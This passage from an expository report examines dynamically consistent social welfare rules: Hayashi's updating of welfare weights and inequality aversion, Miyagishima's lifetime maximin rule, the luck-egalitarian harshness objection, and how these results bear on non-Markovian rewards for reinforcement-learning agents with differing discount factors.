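where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities of Anna and Ben. Equal sharing now scores 172 and giving Ben all the money scores 156, so the plan stands. The 12 and the 2 are what Ben and Anna would have received if the coin had landed the other way.

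The new formula is still quadratic, meaning that no term multiplies more than two utilities together. Epstein and Segal's axioms, which include a preference for randomizing between equally good options that divide opinion, hold after the toss if they held before it, but equal treatment of Anna and Ben does not. Hayashi later found similarly that anonymity does not recur, although other axioms do.

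Similar conditions appear in work on how individuals choose when they are unsure of the probabilities. Eichberger and Grant, in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences with Quadratic Beliefs*, describe a family of preferences whose consistent updates also belong to the family. They use a symmetry axiom that Epstein and Segal also used. Gumen and Savochkin (2013), in *Dynamically stable preferences*, call preferences dynamically stable if they are dynamically consistent and have the same structure before and after an update.

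An earlier version of *Dynamically Stable Preferences* considers people who judge each gamble by the least favourable of several probability estimates. Their preferences are stable only if they in effect use a single estimate, which means giving up this form of caution. Their way of judging gambles closely resembles the smallest-total rule, with the least favourable estimate in place of the worst-off person.

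These writers ask whether a whole family of preferences is closed under updating, while Hayashi tests each axiom individually. The two tests can give different results. For example, the rankings that add up totals with equal weights form a closed family when everyone has the same discount factor. Every ranking in that family is anonymous, yet anonymity on its own fails Hayashi's test.

### Who decides when the start is?

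Hayashi doesn't want groups to give up anonymity. He finds it appealing at the beginning, before anyone has a history, provided people agree that the beginning is special. He adds that whether an axiom recurs is a separate question from whether it makes sense at the start. The cake eater's birthday defence is the same argument, that an exception for the first date is acceptable if there is a reason for it besides the date being first.

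Some groups have a clear date from which to start counting, such as the day business partners sign a contract on equal terms. For a group without one, anonymity raises the same problem as drifting weights, because choosing the start can amount to choosing the outcome. In the example with equal discount factors, the smallest-total rule favours futures of (3, 0) if the count includes this year, when Anna has had nothing and Ben has had 4. If the count begins next year, the rule favours (1, 1). Anna gains from the earlier date and Ben from the later one. In a larger group, a majority that had done well so far could vote to start counting today.

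Epstein and Segal can calculate the weights for any later date once someone supplies a starting date and the weights that applied then, but they describe their model as "agnostic" about both. One of their examples shows how the choice of date can change the conclusion. In it, surgeons can exchange organs between people without cost or risk, so when someone's organ fails, society could draw lots to choose a healthy person who must swap with them. Epstein and Segal reject this because, viewed from before the failure, the patient has already lost a fair lottery over whose organ would fail. But if equal weights are restored after the failure, the two people have equal claims to the healthy organ, and the argument for drawing lots returns.

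Most people would reject the forced exchange, but probably because they think people have a right to their own organs rather than because the patient had a fair chance. Their agreement with the verdict is therefore weak evidence for the starting date used to reach it.

Hayashi's condition requires people to agree on a start, but it doesn't specify who has to agree or what follows if they don't. Agreement would be easiest before anyone knew how they would fare, but a village that has kept accounts for thirty years is past that point. Newcomers make agreement harder still, because someone born in year 30 was never equal to anyone in year 1. Anyone who wants lifetimes to be equal has to defend a particular starting date. A society that instead adds up totals with equal weights can avoid this argument if everyone discounts at the same rate, because it then ranks futures the same way whichever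 year it starts from.

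## How past outcomes change each person's weight

When everyone has the same discount factor, only two families of rankings satisfy Hayashi's six recurrent axioms. One does not depend on what people have already received, while the other uses it to change each person's weight according to an exact formula.

### Additive and exponential rankings

Let $U_i$ be person $i$'s discounted future total. The two families of rankings score an option as follows, where a higher score is better.

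$$\text{Additive: } \sum_i a_i U_i \qquad\qquad \text{Exponential: } -\sum_i a_i e^{-\lambda U_i}$$

Each person's welfare weight, $a_i$, is positive, and the weights add up to one. In the exponential family, $\lambda$ is a positive number that measures inequality aversion. As someone's total rises, $e^{-\lambda U_i}$ shrinks towards zero, so each further gain adds less to the score. If Anna and Ben have equal weights and she is one unit better off, a small gain for her counts 37 per cent as much as the same gain for him when $\lambda = 1$, and 90 per cent as much when $\lambda = 0.1$.

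The village can choose the well, which gives Anna and Ben 4 each, or the road, which gives Anna 9 and Ben 1. Its choice depends on $\lambda$. The weights below are one half each.

| Ranking | Well (4, 4) | Road (9, 1) | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 5 | Road |
| Exponential, λ = 0.1 | −0.670 | −0.656 | Road |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | −0.018 | −0.184 | Well |

Hayashi derives the two families from separability and shift covariance. Separability, together with the more basic axioms, means that the score must be a sum, with a separate function $\phi_i$ of each person's total. Shift covariance means that adding an amount $c$ to everyone's total leaves the ranking unchanged. Two sums of this kind can produce the same ranking only if they differ merely in scale and starting point, so

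$$\phi_i(U_i + c) = \psi(c)\,\phi_i(U_i) + \zeta_i(c)$$

where $\psi(c)$ is a change of scale and $\zeta_i(c)$ a change of starting point. Straight lines and exponentials are the only increasing functions that fit, and inequality aversion excludes exponentials that curve upwards. Everyone has the same $\lambda$ because the change of scale is the same for everyone.

A drawback of shift covariance is that society must treat a gap between 1 and 2 exactly as it treats a gap between 101 and 102, so it can't worry more about inequality when people are close to starvation.

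### Deriving the updating rule

Suppose $t$ periods have passed. Let $P_i$ be what person $i$ has received so far, discounted back to the start, and let $F_i$ be the future total measured from today. With a common discount factor $\beta$, the lifetime total is $P_i + \beta^t F_i$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each person's term in the original score splits in two:

$$a_i e^{-\lambda (P_i + \beta^t F_i)} = \left(a_i e^{-\lambda P_i}\right) \times e^{-\lambda \beta^t F_i}$$

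Nothing society does now can change the part in brackets, so it acts as a new weight. The rest is an exponential score for the future, with $\lambda\beta^t$ in place of $\lambda$. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one gives the rule in Hayashi's Theorem 1:

$$a_i(t) = \frac{a_i e^{-\lambda P_i}}{\sum_j a_j e^{-\lambda P_j}}, \qquad \lambda(t) = \lambda \beta^t$$

The better someone's past outcomes have been, therefore, the less that person counts. Society needs to keep only one running total per person, not the whole history.

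In the additive family, the lifetime score is $\sum_i a_i P_i + \beta^t \sum_i a_i F_i$. The past term adds the same number to every option's score, and $\beta^t$ multiplies every option's future term by the same factor. Neither changes the ranking, so each person's weight remains $a_i$.

The theorem's converse also holds. Any society that satisfies the six axioms at the start and is dynamically consistent must follow one of these two rules, and it can't switch families later. If it is averse to inequality, it must take past utilities into account.

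### The fable in numbers

To work out what Ant and Grasshopper should each get in winter, suppose a unit of food gives one unit of utility, the animals start with equal weights, $\lambda$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In summer Ant eats one unit and Grasshopper eats two. Ant's new weight is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^{-2})$, or 0.731, and Grasshopper's is 0.269. Inequality aversion falls to 0.9.

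Society gives each bit of food to whichever animal's gain counts for more. Even after Ant has eaten the whole remaining unit, another bite for him would count for 0.731 × $e^{-0.9}$ = 0.297, against 0.269 for Grasshopper's first bite. Ant therefore gets everything, which brings his lifetime total to 1.9, slightly below the 2 that Grasshopper enjoyed in summer.

| Food left in winter | Ant gets | Grasshopper gets | Lifetime totals (Ant, Grasshopper) |
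|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 0 | (1.9, 2) |
| 3 units | 2.06 | 0.94 | (2.85, 2.85) |

With three units left, society can make the lifetime totals equal. Ant needs 1.11 units more than Grasshopper, because a winter unit is worth only 0.9 of a summer unit. Grasshopper gets nothing unless more than 1.11 units are left.

An additive society with equal weights is indifferent between the fable's two endings, because a unit of food adds the same amount to the total whoever eats it.

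These splits don't depend on $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ shifts more weight to Ant but also makes society more reluctant to let one animal get far ahead in winter, and the two effects cancel out. But $\lambda$ does matter when food is worth more to one animal than to the other. Suppose giving Grasshopper half a unit would keep him alive and give him a utility of 3, but lower Ant's utility by 0.5. Society shares the food if $\lambda = 1$ but not if $\lambda = 2$.

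A larger $\lambda$ favours whoever has the lower lifetime total, which in this case is Ant, even if he keeps all the food. So it is misleading here to suggest, as Hayashi does, that a larger initial $\lambda$ makes society more supportive of redistribution in winter.

In the ancient ending, the ant refuses to share because the cicada sang instead of working. The rule reaches the same ending using only utilities, so it doesn't distinguish someone who ate little because he was saving from someone who ate little because he was ill. If Ant had eaten two units in summer and Grasshopper had sung on an empty stomach, Grasshopper's weight in winter would be 0.88 and he would get the whole unit, even if Ant had stored it. Anyone who thinks the savings belong to Ant because he saved them needs a principle beyond the theorem.

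### Why inequality aversion has to fade

The fall in $\lambda$ is less intuitive than the change in weights. Suppose Anna and Ben have lived identical lives for twenty years, so their weights are still equal. They again choose between the well, which gives them 4 each, and the road, which gives one of them 9 and the other 1. These numbers now cover everything from year 20 onwards. $\lambda$ was 1 in year 0 and has fallen to 0.12. The well scores −0.615 and the road −0.610, so a village that would have built the well in year 0 builds the road in year 20.

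Dynamic consistency requires $\lambda$ to have changed by year 20. Seen from year 0, the gap of 8 between Anna and Ben under the road adds less than 1 to the gap between their lifetime totals, because it is so far in the future. The village therefore preferred the road for year 20 from the start. If $\lambda$ were still 1 when year 20 arrived, the village would reverse that preference.

Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the discounting is acceptable. A defender can say that society still cares as much about unequal lifetimes, and that the remaining years are a smaller part of each lifetime. But this defense relies on valuing year 20 by how little Anna and Ben cared about it in year 0, and Ben's shrinking weight raised the same problem.

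The formula also requires more compensation for old hardships than for recent ones. If Anna fell one unit behind in year 0, she needs 8.2 extra units in year 20 to catch up, but if she fell behind in year 19, she needs only 1.1. The amount grows like interest on a debt, which is reasonable if Anna would willingly have waited twenty years for 8.2 units, but less so if she went hungry and nobody offered her a choice.

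The problem is worse when the discount factor is lower. Inequality aversion halves about every seven years at 0.9 and every 69 years at 0.99. The fading hardly matters for business partners who will divide their profits for three years. In a village with a long history and impatient inhabitants, it would eventually remove most of the concern for equality in future years, and it's hard to see why they should accept that.

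### When people discount differently

If Anna's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, the same derivation produces $\lambda \times 0.9^t$ for her and $\lambda \times 0.5^t$ for him. A single $\lambda$ can no longer describe the ranking. Hayashi's Theorem 2 therefore allows each person a separate $\lambda_i$, as general shift covariance, the weaker version of shift covariance, permits. The updating rules compare as follows, with each set of weights rescaled to add up to one.

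| What changes | Same discount factor | Different discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the additive family | $a_i$ | $a_i \beta_i^t$ |
| Weight in the exponential family | $a_i e^{-\lambda P_i}$ | $a_i e^{-\lambda_i P_i}$ |
| Inequality aversion in the exponential family | $\lambda \beta^t$ | $\lambda_i \beta_i^t$ |

Anna and Ben's society used the additive rule, and the drifting weights kept it to its plan. Hayashi states in Proposition 3 that the additive weights stay constant when discount factors differ. This must be a slip, because constant weights produce the reversal between the early and late plans, and the weights drift in his Theorem 2.

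In the exponential family, the drift is harder to see because $\beta_i^t$ does not multiply the weight directly. But a small gain changes the score in proportion to $a_i\lambda_i$, and $\lambda_i$ shrinks faster for impatient people. Suppose Anna and Ben start with equal weights and equal $\lambda_i$, and their discounted past totals are still equal in year 10. If neither has anything else to look forward to, a small gain for Anna then counts 357 times as much as the same gain for Ben. Compensating people for past hardship therefore doesn't stop the impatient from losing influence.

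### What the theorems need

Applying these formulas requires comparing utilities between people, and the results are sensitive to the units. If we counted Grasshopper's food in half-units, his summer total would be 4 instead of 2, and Ant's weight in winter would rise from 0.731 to 0.953, even though nothing about either animal's life would have changed.

The theorems require at least three people because separability adds nothing when there are only two. If one of the two fares the same under both options, the Pareto principle already settles the choice. The fable has only two animals, but Hayashi notes that we can add a third whose utility never changes.

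Each person must also discount at a constant rate, and what they enjoyed before must not affect how much they enjoy things now. This rules out people whose impatience changes as a reward approaches, and people who suffer more in a bad year because they got used to luxury. Hayashi says he doesn't know what should replace shift covariance for more general utility functions.

The most contestable assumption is that each person is one self over time. Grasshopper's summer meals reduce his claim in winter because the formula counts him as a single beneficiary whose good and bad seasons offset each other. Someone who thinks our later selves have their own claims would say that Grasshopper's winter self has had nothing to eat, and on that view the theorems don't apply.

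### Rewards that depend on history

The additive rule for people who discount differently has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is usually Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current situation and action.

If a goal satisfies a standard set of axioms for choice under risk, a reward exists for it, but calculating that reward may require the whole history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the extra condition that makes a Markovian reward possible. Adding the same first step to two futures must multiply the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Anna and Ben's combined preferences violate this condition, because a year's delay multiplies the strength of preference by 0.9 when the futures differ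 only for Anna and by 0.5 when they differ only for Ben.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves an impossibility theorem about this conflict. The theorem assumes that the individual and combined preferences satisfy the axioms for choice under risk and are dynamically consistent, and that the combined preference ranks two options equally whenever every individual does. If discount factors can differ, no Markovian way of combining the preferences meets these conditions. The result resembles those on groups that ignore the past, but it covers agents whose actions change the situations they face later. The closest earlier results concern streams of consumption.

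To illustrate the problem, Pitis describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value seen from the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

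The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step, which is Hayashi's additive rule without the rescaling. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on scores 2.70 and one more day of play scores 2.68, so the agent starts work. Pitis also lets discount factors depend on the situation and the action, so the weights can depend on what happened as well as on how much time has passed.

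This needs very little memory. Even with two possible actions a day, there are over a billion possible histories after thirty days, but the agent has to store only one extra number for each objective.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that a step counter is enough when discount factors are fixed and the aim is to maximize the sum of everyone's discounted rewards. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a one-time cost of $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is two thirds and Bob's is one third.

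| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but their total is highest if they wait two years. An agent that weighed them equally every year would keep postponing the work. Under the additive rule, their weights after two years are 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent expands the hotel. If it can't count the years, the better of its two fixed choices is never to expand. It does slightly better by expanding with a probability of one quarter each year, which gives 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues give the probabilities the other way round, but that would give only 13.25.)

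Forgetting the past doesn't make the best strategy easier to find either. Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy without memory is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. They can efficiently find the best strategy that uses a counter, provided the discount factors aren't extremely close together. In the long run, that strategy does whatever is best for the most patient person and uses the others' preferences only to break ties.

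Pitis worries that dynamic consistency lets the first day's preferences control all later ones, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. After every step, the agent mixes the weights it has carried forward, which get a share of $\eta$, with the weights it would choose if it were starting over. In a version of the work and play example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play instead of constant play.

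| η | What the agent does | Value seen from the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At 0.9, the agent can follow its new preferences after about two weeks and lose only 3 per cent, judged by the standards of the first day. The loss is small partly because those standards give the distant future so little weight. If the objectives gave it more weight, departing from the original plan after two weeks could lead to a much larger loss.

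The counter and these mixed weights don't record how well each person has fared, so they can't compensate anyone for a bad past. Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that a single Markovian reward can't express the goal of maximizing the smallest of several reward totals, except in special cases such as when the same total is always the smallest. An agent that followed the exponential rule would have to store each person's running total $P_i$ as well as the date.

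## Putting the worst-off first without ignoring the past

Hayashi's rules must compare people's utilities to compensate them for a bad past, and the result depends on the units used to measure utility. Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, looks for a fair ranking without comparing utilities, using only what each person consumes and how that person ranks different streams of consumption.

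His example concerns two people of the same age. Al was born rich and lived comfortably, while Bill was born poor and lived in hardship. Al has since wasted his wealth and Bill has saved, so Bill is now better off. Should society move some of Bill's money to Al?

### Where the contradiction arises

Al consumes 20 in year 0 and nothing afterwards. Bill consumes nothing in year 0 and 10 in every later year. A transfer from Bill to Al would leave Al with 2 and Bill with 8 in each later year.

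Miyagishima first considers a principle called Transfer to the Worst-Off, which applies when everyone has the same preferences and will consume a constant amount from now on. If one person has nothing and everyone else has something, society must prefer a transfer to that person from someone else, as long as the giver stays ahead. What either of them consumed in the past makes no difference.

Proposition 1 is that no social ranking can satisfy this principle together with the Pareto principle and dynamic consistency, which Miyagishima calls time consistency. In the proof, both people have a discount factor of one half, and each unit of consumption counts as one unit of utility. Consuming a constant amount each year from year 1 onwards then adds that amount to a person's total discounted utility, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

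| Year 0 | From year 1 | Bill consumes | Al consumes | Totals (Bill, Al) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al had 20, Bill 0 | A: no transfer | 0, then 10 a year | 20, then 0 a year | (10, 20) |
| Al had 20, Bill 0 | B: Bill gives Al 2 | 0, then 8 a year | 20, then 2 a year | (8, 22) |
| Each had 8 | C: Al gives Bill 2 | 8, then 2 a year | 8, then 12 a year | (10, 20) |
| Each had 8 | D: no transfer | 8, then 0 a year | 8, then 14 a year | (8, 22) |

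After the first history, Al has nothing in year 1, so society must prefer B to A. Dynamic consistency requires it to have preferred B to A in year 0 as well. After the second history, Bill has nothing, so society must prefer C to D, and must also have done so in year 0. But A and C give each person the same total, and so do B and D, so the Pareto principle requires society to be indifferent within each pair. Society would then have to prefer totals of (8, 22) to (10, 20), and also the reverse.

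Miyagishima gives up Transfer to the Worst-Off, on the grounds that it ignores responsibility for past choices. An earlier working paper, *Equity and time consistency for intertemporal social decisions* (Miyagishima 2019), also explores weakening dynamic consistency so that it applies only when people discount alike and have just fared equally. The resulting society considers only the future and gives priority to whoever will fare worst. It would take from Bill in year 1, even though in year 0 it preferred to let him keep his savings. If Bill expected this, he would have less reason to save.

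Another solution is to drop the Pareto principle. Suppose society takes the square root of each person's consumption in each year, discounts it at one half, and adds everything up. It approves both transfers and never reverses itself. But it ranks D above B, although Al and Bill are each indifferent between them. It counts a hungry year as bad even for someone who willingly accepted it in exchange for an earlier feast.

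### Measuring a whole life

Miyagishima replaces Transfer to the Worst-Off with a requirement of equality only between lives in which consumption is constant from the start. If Anna would consume 4 every year and Ben 10, society must rank it at least as good for Anna to consume 5 every year and Ben 8. Neither is responsible for a gap that has existed since year 0.

Theorem 2 shows that, together with the Pareto principle, dynamic consistency and a continuity condition, this requirement leaves exactly one rule. For each person, society finds the constant yearly consumption that the person would consider as good as his or her actual life, past included:

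$$\psi_i = u_i^{-1}\left((1-\delta_i)\sum_{t \ge 0} \delta_i^t\, u_i(c_{it})\right)$$

Here $c_{it}$ is what person $i$ consumes in year $t$, $u_i$ is their utility from one year's consumption, and $\delta_i$ is their discount factor. The inverse $u_i^{-1}$ turns utility back into consumption. Society then makes the smallest $\psi_i$ as large as possible, a rule called maximin.

With a discount factor of one half and utility equal to consumption, $\psi_i$ is half the person's total. The table compares this rule with the one based only on the future.

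| | No transfer (Bill, Al) | Bill gives Al 2 (Bill, Al) | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | (5, 10) | (4, 11) | No transfer |
| Future only | (10, 0) | (8, 2) | Transfer |

The proof of the theorem uses the same steps that led to the contradiction. Dynamic consistency turns a choice in year 1 into a choice between whole lives in year 0. The Pareto principle then lets us replace each life with its constant equivalent, and the equality requirement determines the choice between constant lives.

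Doubling the numbers in Al's utility function doesn't change his constant equivalent, so the rule avoids Hayashi's problem with units. But it assumes that two people who consume the same constant amount are equally well off, and someone who has to spend half of that amount on medicine could reasonably disagree.

Like the smallest-total rule, maximin violates the stricter Pareto principle. Miyagishima therefore also characterizes a leximin version, which satisfies the principle by breaking ties with the next smallest amounts, and so on. This version isn't continuous: it ranks (5, 100) above (5, 10), but reverses that ranking if the 5 in the first option drops to 4.99. Hayashi concedes that his continuity axiom excludes interesting rules such as leximin, and says that allowing them would require working out how these priorities should change with history.

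### Why the priority is absolute

Under either version, no gain for Al is large enough to justify making Bill worse off if Bill has had the worse life. Hayashi's exponential rules approach this position only as inequality aversion grows without limit. Miyagishima acknowledges that the equality requirement is strong, but derives it from two conditions that look much weaker.

The first, Equity for Equals, supports a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person when they have the same preferences and the same past consumption. The second, Invariance on Constant Allocations, requires the ranking of constant lives, in which every year is the same, not to depend on people's preferences. Miyagishima argues that discounting and the wish to smooth consumption over time are irrelevant to such lives.

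Together, the two conditions can produce an extreme result. Suppose, for example, that Anna and Ben both discount at one half. For each of them, the first 10 units of consumption are worth 10 each, and any further units are worth 1 each. Both consumed 30 units in year 0.

| | Each year from year 1 (Anna, Ben) | Constant equivalents (Anna, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | (2, 9) | (7, 15) |
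| After the transfer | (3, 8) | (7.5, 10) |

Equity for Equals supports the transfer of one unit each year from Ben to Anna. But in terms of constant lives, Ben loses 5 and Anna gains only 0.5. Invariance then requires society to accept this exchange between constant lives regardless of people's preferences. If consumption above 10 units were worth even less, the same argument would justify a larger loss for Ben or a smaller gain for Anna.

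Invariance is the condition to question here. Miyagishima points out that it excludes many plausible rules, including those that add up comparable utilities after giving less weight to gains for people already well off. These rules can balance Anna's gain against Ben's loss, but only if someone can compare their utilities.

### Is the rule too harsh on Al?

Luck egalitarians think it is unjust for people to be worse off through no choice or fault of their own. They distinguish brute luck, such as being hit by a meteorite, from option luck, such as losing money on shares (Brouwer and Kloeg 2025, *Luck egalitarianism*). Most want society to compensate people for bad brute luck but not bad option luck. Al is poor because he spent his money, so on the strictest version of this view he has no claim on Bill.

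Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, argues that this is too harsh. In her best-known example, an uninsured driver causes a crash by making an illegal turn. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, an ambulance crew could justly leave him to die by the road. Anderson objects that several such theories guarantee equality only before people make their first adult choices. She would guarantee law-abiding citizens access to the social conditions of freedom "at all times", while limiting the range of goods society provides. Al could then claim basic support no matter how he had spent his inheritance, but not an equal share of Bill's savings.

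According to Brouwer and Kloeg, some luck egalitarians accept the harsh conclusion, while others add a second value or argue that luck egalitarianism itself requires public insurance. *The Harshness Objection is Not (too) Harsh for Luck Egalitarianism* (2022) defends a version based on equal treatment and argues that this version does not support health care policies that disrespect the imprudent. Society could also prevent cases like Al's by making everyone pay into a pension. Anderson objects that luck egalitarians can defend compulsory schemes only by telling citizens they are too stupid to run their own lives. That seems too quick, since Bill might welcome a compulsory pension simply to avoid having to rescue Al.

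Miyagishima thinks Al should bear some responsibility but that leaving him in severe poverty would be too harsh. He notes that his rule can support a transfer to Al if Bill's future is good enough. If Bill could consume 30 a year instead of 10, his constant equivalent would be 15 and Al's 10, so society would move 5 a year from Bill to Al, bringing both constant equivalents to 12.5.

But Al gets this help because Bill is rich, not because Al is hungry. If Bill had 20 a year or less, Al would get nothing for the rest of his life. For any transfer to the worst-off person that society supports after one history, society would oppose the same transfer if that person had been extravagant enough, and Miyagishima even presents this as an advantage. So no level of poverty guarantees help, which is what Anderson objects to.

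The outcome also depends heavily on patience. If Al and Bill had a discount factor of 0.9, Al's year of plenty would count for much less. His constant equivalent without a transfer would be 2 and Bill's 9, so society would take 3.9 a year from Bill. A longer history has the opposite effect. If, with the same discount factor, Al had consumed 10 a year for twenty years and Bill 5, Al would get nothing from year 20 onwards unless Bill could consume more than about 36 a year.

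Like Hayashi's exponential rule, this one doesn't depend on why anyone is poor. If a meteorite had destroyed Al's fortune at the end of year 0, society would still refuse to help him, although a luck egalitarian would compensate him. Conversely, a strict luck egalitarian would let Bill keep all 30 a year if Al had wasted his money. Miyagishima motivates the rule by responsibility for past choices, but it measures lifetime consumption, which doesn't reflect those choices alone when luck affects how much people can consume.

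### Equal treatment after the start

The rule is dynamically consistent but, like the smallest-total rule, it satisfies anonymity in full only at the initial date.

Equity for Equals also fails Hayashi's recurrence test, although it looks more promising because it applies only to people with the same past. One of Miyagishima's own examples shows the failure. Suppose society maximizes the sum of people's constant equivalents rather than the smallest one. In year 0, a transfer between constant lives leaves the sum unchanged, so society accepts it, as Equity for Equals requires. Now suppose two people discount at one half, value each of the first 100 units at 2 and each further unit at 1, and have both consumed 50 in year 0.

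| Each year from year 1 | Constant equivalents | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (400, 0) | (200, 25) | 225 |
| (220, 180) | (110, 95) | 205 |

Society now rejects the transfer, even though society is dynamically consistent and the two people have identical pasts. Miyagishima uses the example to show that the maximin result needs Equity for Equals. The example also shows that a consistent society can approve such transfers in year 0 without being committed to approving them later, so Miyagishima has to assume the condition separately for every history.

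Theorem 2 avoids that assumption by requiring equality only in year 0. Hayashi allows this if people agree that the initial date is special. Al and Bill are the same age, so they could agree to count from birth. People of different ages don't share such a date, and there is no way to choose one for them in Miyagishima's model, in which everyone lives through every period.

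## New information: outcomes that did not happen, and beliefs that must be pooled

So far in this report, "the past" has meant what people received. When a decision depends on chance, it also includes what they could have received but didn't.

### The mother and the coin

In a story by the economist Mark Machina, which Hayashi quotes, a mother has one treat for her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to put this preference in writing. Abigail wins. Benjamin produces the signed statement and argues that his mother should toss again because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She says "You had your chance!" and gives the treat to Abigail.

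If she had tossed again after Benjamin lost, but would have let him keep the treat had he won the first toss, his chance of getting it would have been ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. Dynamic consistency would then require her to have favoured these lopsided odds from the start. She avoids this by refusing to toss again, but her refusal depends on an outcome that didn't happen, Benjamin winning the first toss.

The mother breaks a principle that decision theorists call consequentialism, which requires that a choice not depend on what would have happened in events that did not occur. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) compares violating it to falling for a framing effect, where immaterial details sway the decision. That criticism is reasonable when someone is choosing an insurance policy for herself, but it is less convincing for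 the mother, who, like Epstein and Segal, counts Benjamin's lost chance as part of treating him fairly.

### What follows if society ignores lost chances

Suppose the mother did ignore the lost chance. She is indifferent between Abigail and Benjamin getting the treat, and would remain indifferent however the coin landed. Dynamic consistency then implies that the plan "Abigail if heads, Benjamin if tails" is as good as "Abigail either way", so she has no reason to toss the coin.

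Peter Diamond argued for coin tosses in 1967 as an objection to a theorem by John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society all maximize expected utility, and society respects the Pareto principle, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether society tosses a coin between two people or gives everything to one of them, although only the coin toss gives the other person what Diamond called a "fair shake".

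Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, report Harsanyi's reply that Diamond started his analysis too late. Before learning who they are, people face a "great lottery of life" over their identities, and once we include that lottery, Harsanyi sees no reason to prefer the coin toss. By this reasoning, the mother could give every treat to Abigail and justify it to Benjamin by saying that he might have been his sister. Any inequality can be made to look like the result of a fair draw if the analysis starts early enough.

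Differences in belief cause a separate problem. Suppose Anna thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80 per cent and Ben thinks it is 20 per cent. One bet pays Anna if it rains and Ben if it stays dry, and a second bet does the reverse. Both people strictly prefer the first bet, because each expects to win it. We can choose the prizes so that society is indifferent between Anna winning hers and Ben winning his. If that indifference holds in any weather, dynamic consistency makes society indifferent between the two bets as well, which violates the Pareto principle because both people strictly prefer the first.

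Hayashi cites several theorems that generalize these examples. Peter Hammond showed in 1996 that a social choice rule can satisfy the Pareto principle, be dynamically consistent and ignore outcomes that did not happen only if it adds up utilities. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if society maximizes expected utility and satisfies the Pareto principle, individuals must have the same beliefs. Mongin and Pivato showed in 2015, without assuming expected utility, that if society satisfies the Pareto principle, is dynamically consistent and ranks outcomes the same way in every state of the world, then everyone must maximize expected utility with the same beliefs, and society must add up their utilities.

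A society that ignores lost chances can still dislike unequal outcomes, but only if it measures people's prospects in a particular way. Mongin and Pivato give an example with two people, A and B, and two plans that depend on a coin toss.

| | Heads (A, B) | Tails (A, B) | Each person's average | Sum of square roots after either toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | (9, 81) | (81, 9) | 45 | 12 |
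| Second plan | (25, 64) | (64, 25) | 44.5 | 13 |

Adding up square roots gives less weight to gains for people who already have a lot. A society that does this prefers the second plan whether the toss comes up heads or tails. But before the toss, if it takes the square root of each person's average, it prefers the first plan, because 45 is more than 44.5.

*Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty* (Gonzalez and Huynh, 2026) rules out such reversals by requiring that if society would choose the same plan in every state, it also chooses that plan before knowing the state. Together with some standard conditions, this requirement forces society to use the same formula across states as across people. In this example, society would have to use square roots to judge each person's prospects too. The first plan would then be worth 36 to each person and the second 42.25, so society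 would prefer the second plan both before and after learning the state.

This restores consistency without giving the mother a reason to toss her coin. Gonzalez and Huynh arrive at two families of rules, one that uses averages of this kind and one that considers only the smallest or largest utility. Under all of these rules, tossing the coin is exactly as good as handing Abigail the treat, because both plans contain the same four utilities, two ones and two zeros, across the two children and the two ways the coin can land. Gonzalez and Huynh also impose the same procedure for dealing with uncertainty on everybody, so their result doesn't help when people's beliefs differ.

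### Hayashi's rule for unrealised outcomes

Hayashi's own solution is to let the social ranking depend on what would have happened otherwise. The recurrent axioms, restated for expected utilities, again leave an additive family and an exponential one. If everyone has the same beliefs, additive weights never change. In the exponential family, they follow a rule like the one for past utilities, with probabilities in place of discount factors:

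$$a_i' = \frac{a_i e^{-\lambda M_i}}{\sum_j a_j e^{-\lambda M_j}}, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda\, p(E)$$

Here $E$ is the event that occurred and $p(E)$ is its probability. $M_i$ is what person $i$ missed, which is the sum, over the states that did not occur, of each state's probability times the utility that person would have received in it. The more someone stood to gain in those states, the less that person counts now.

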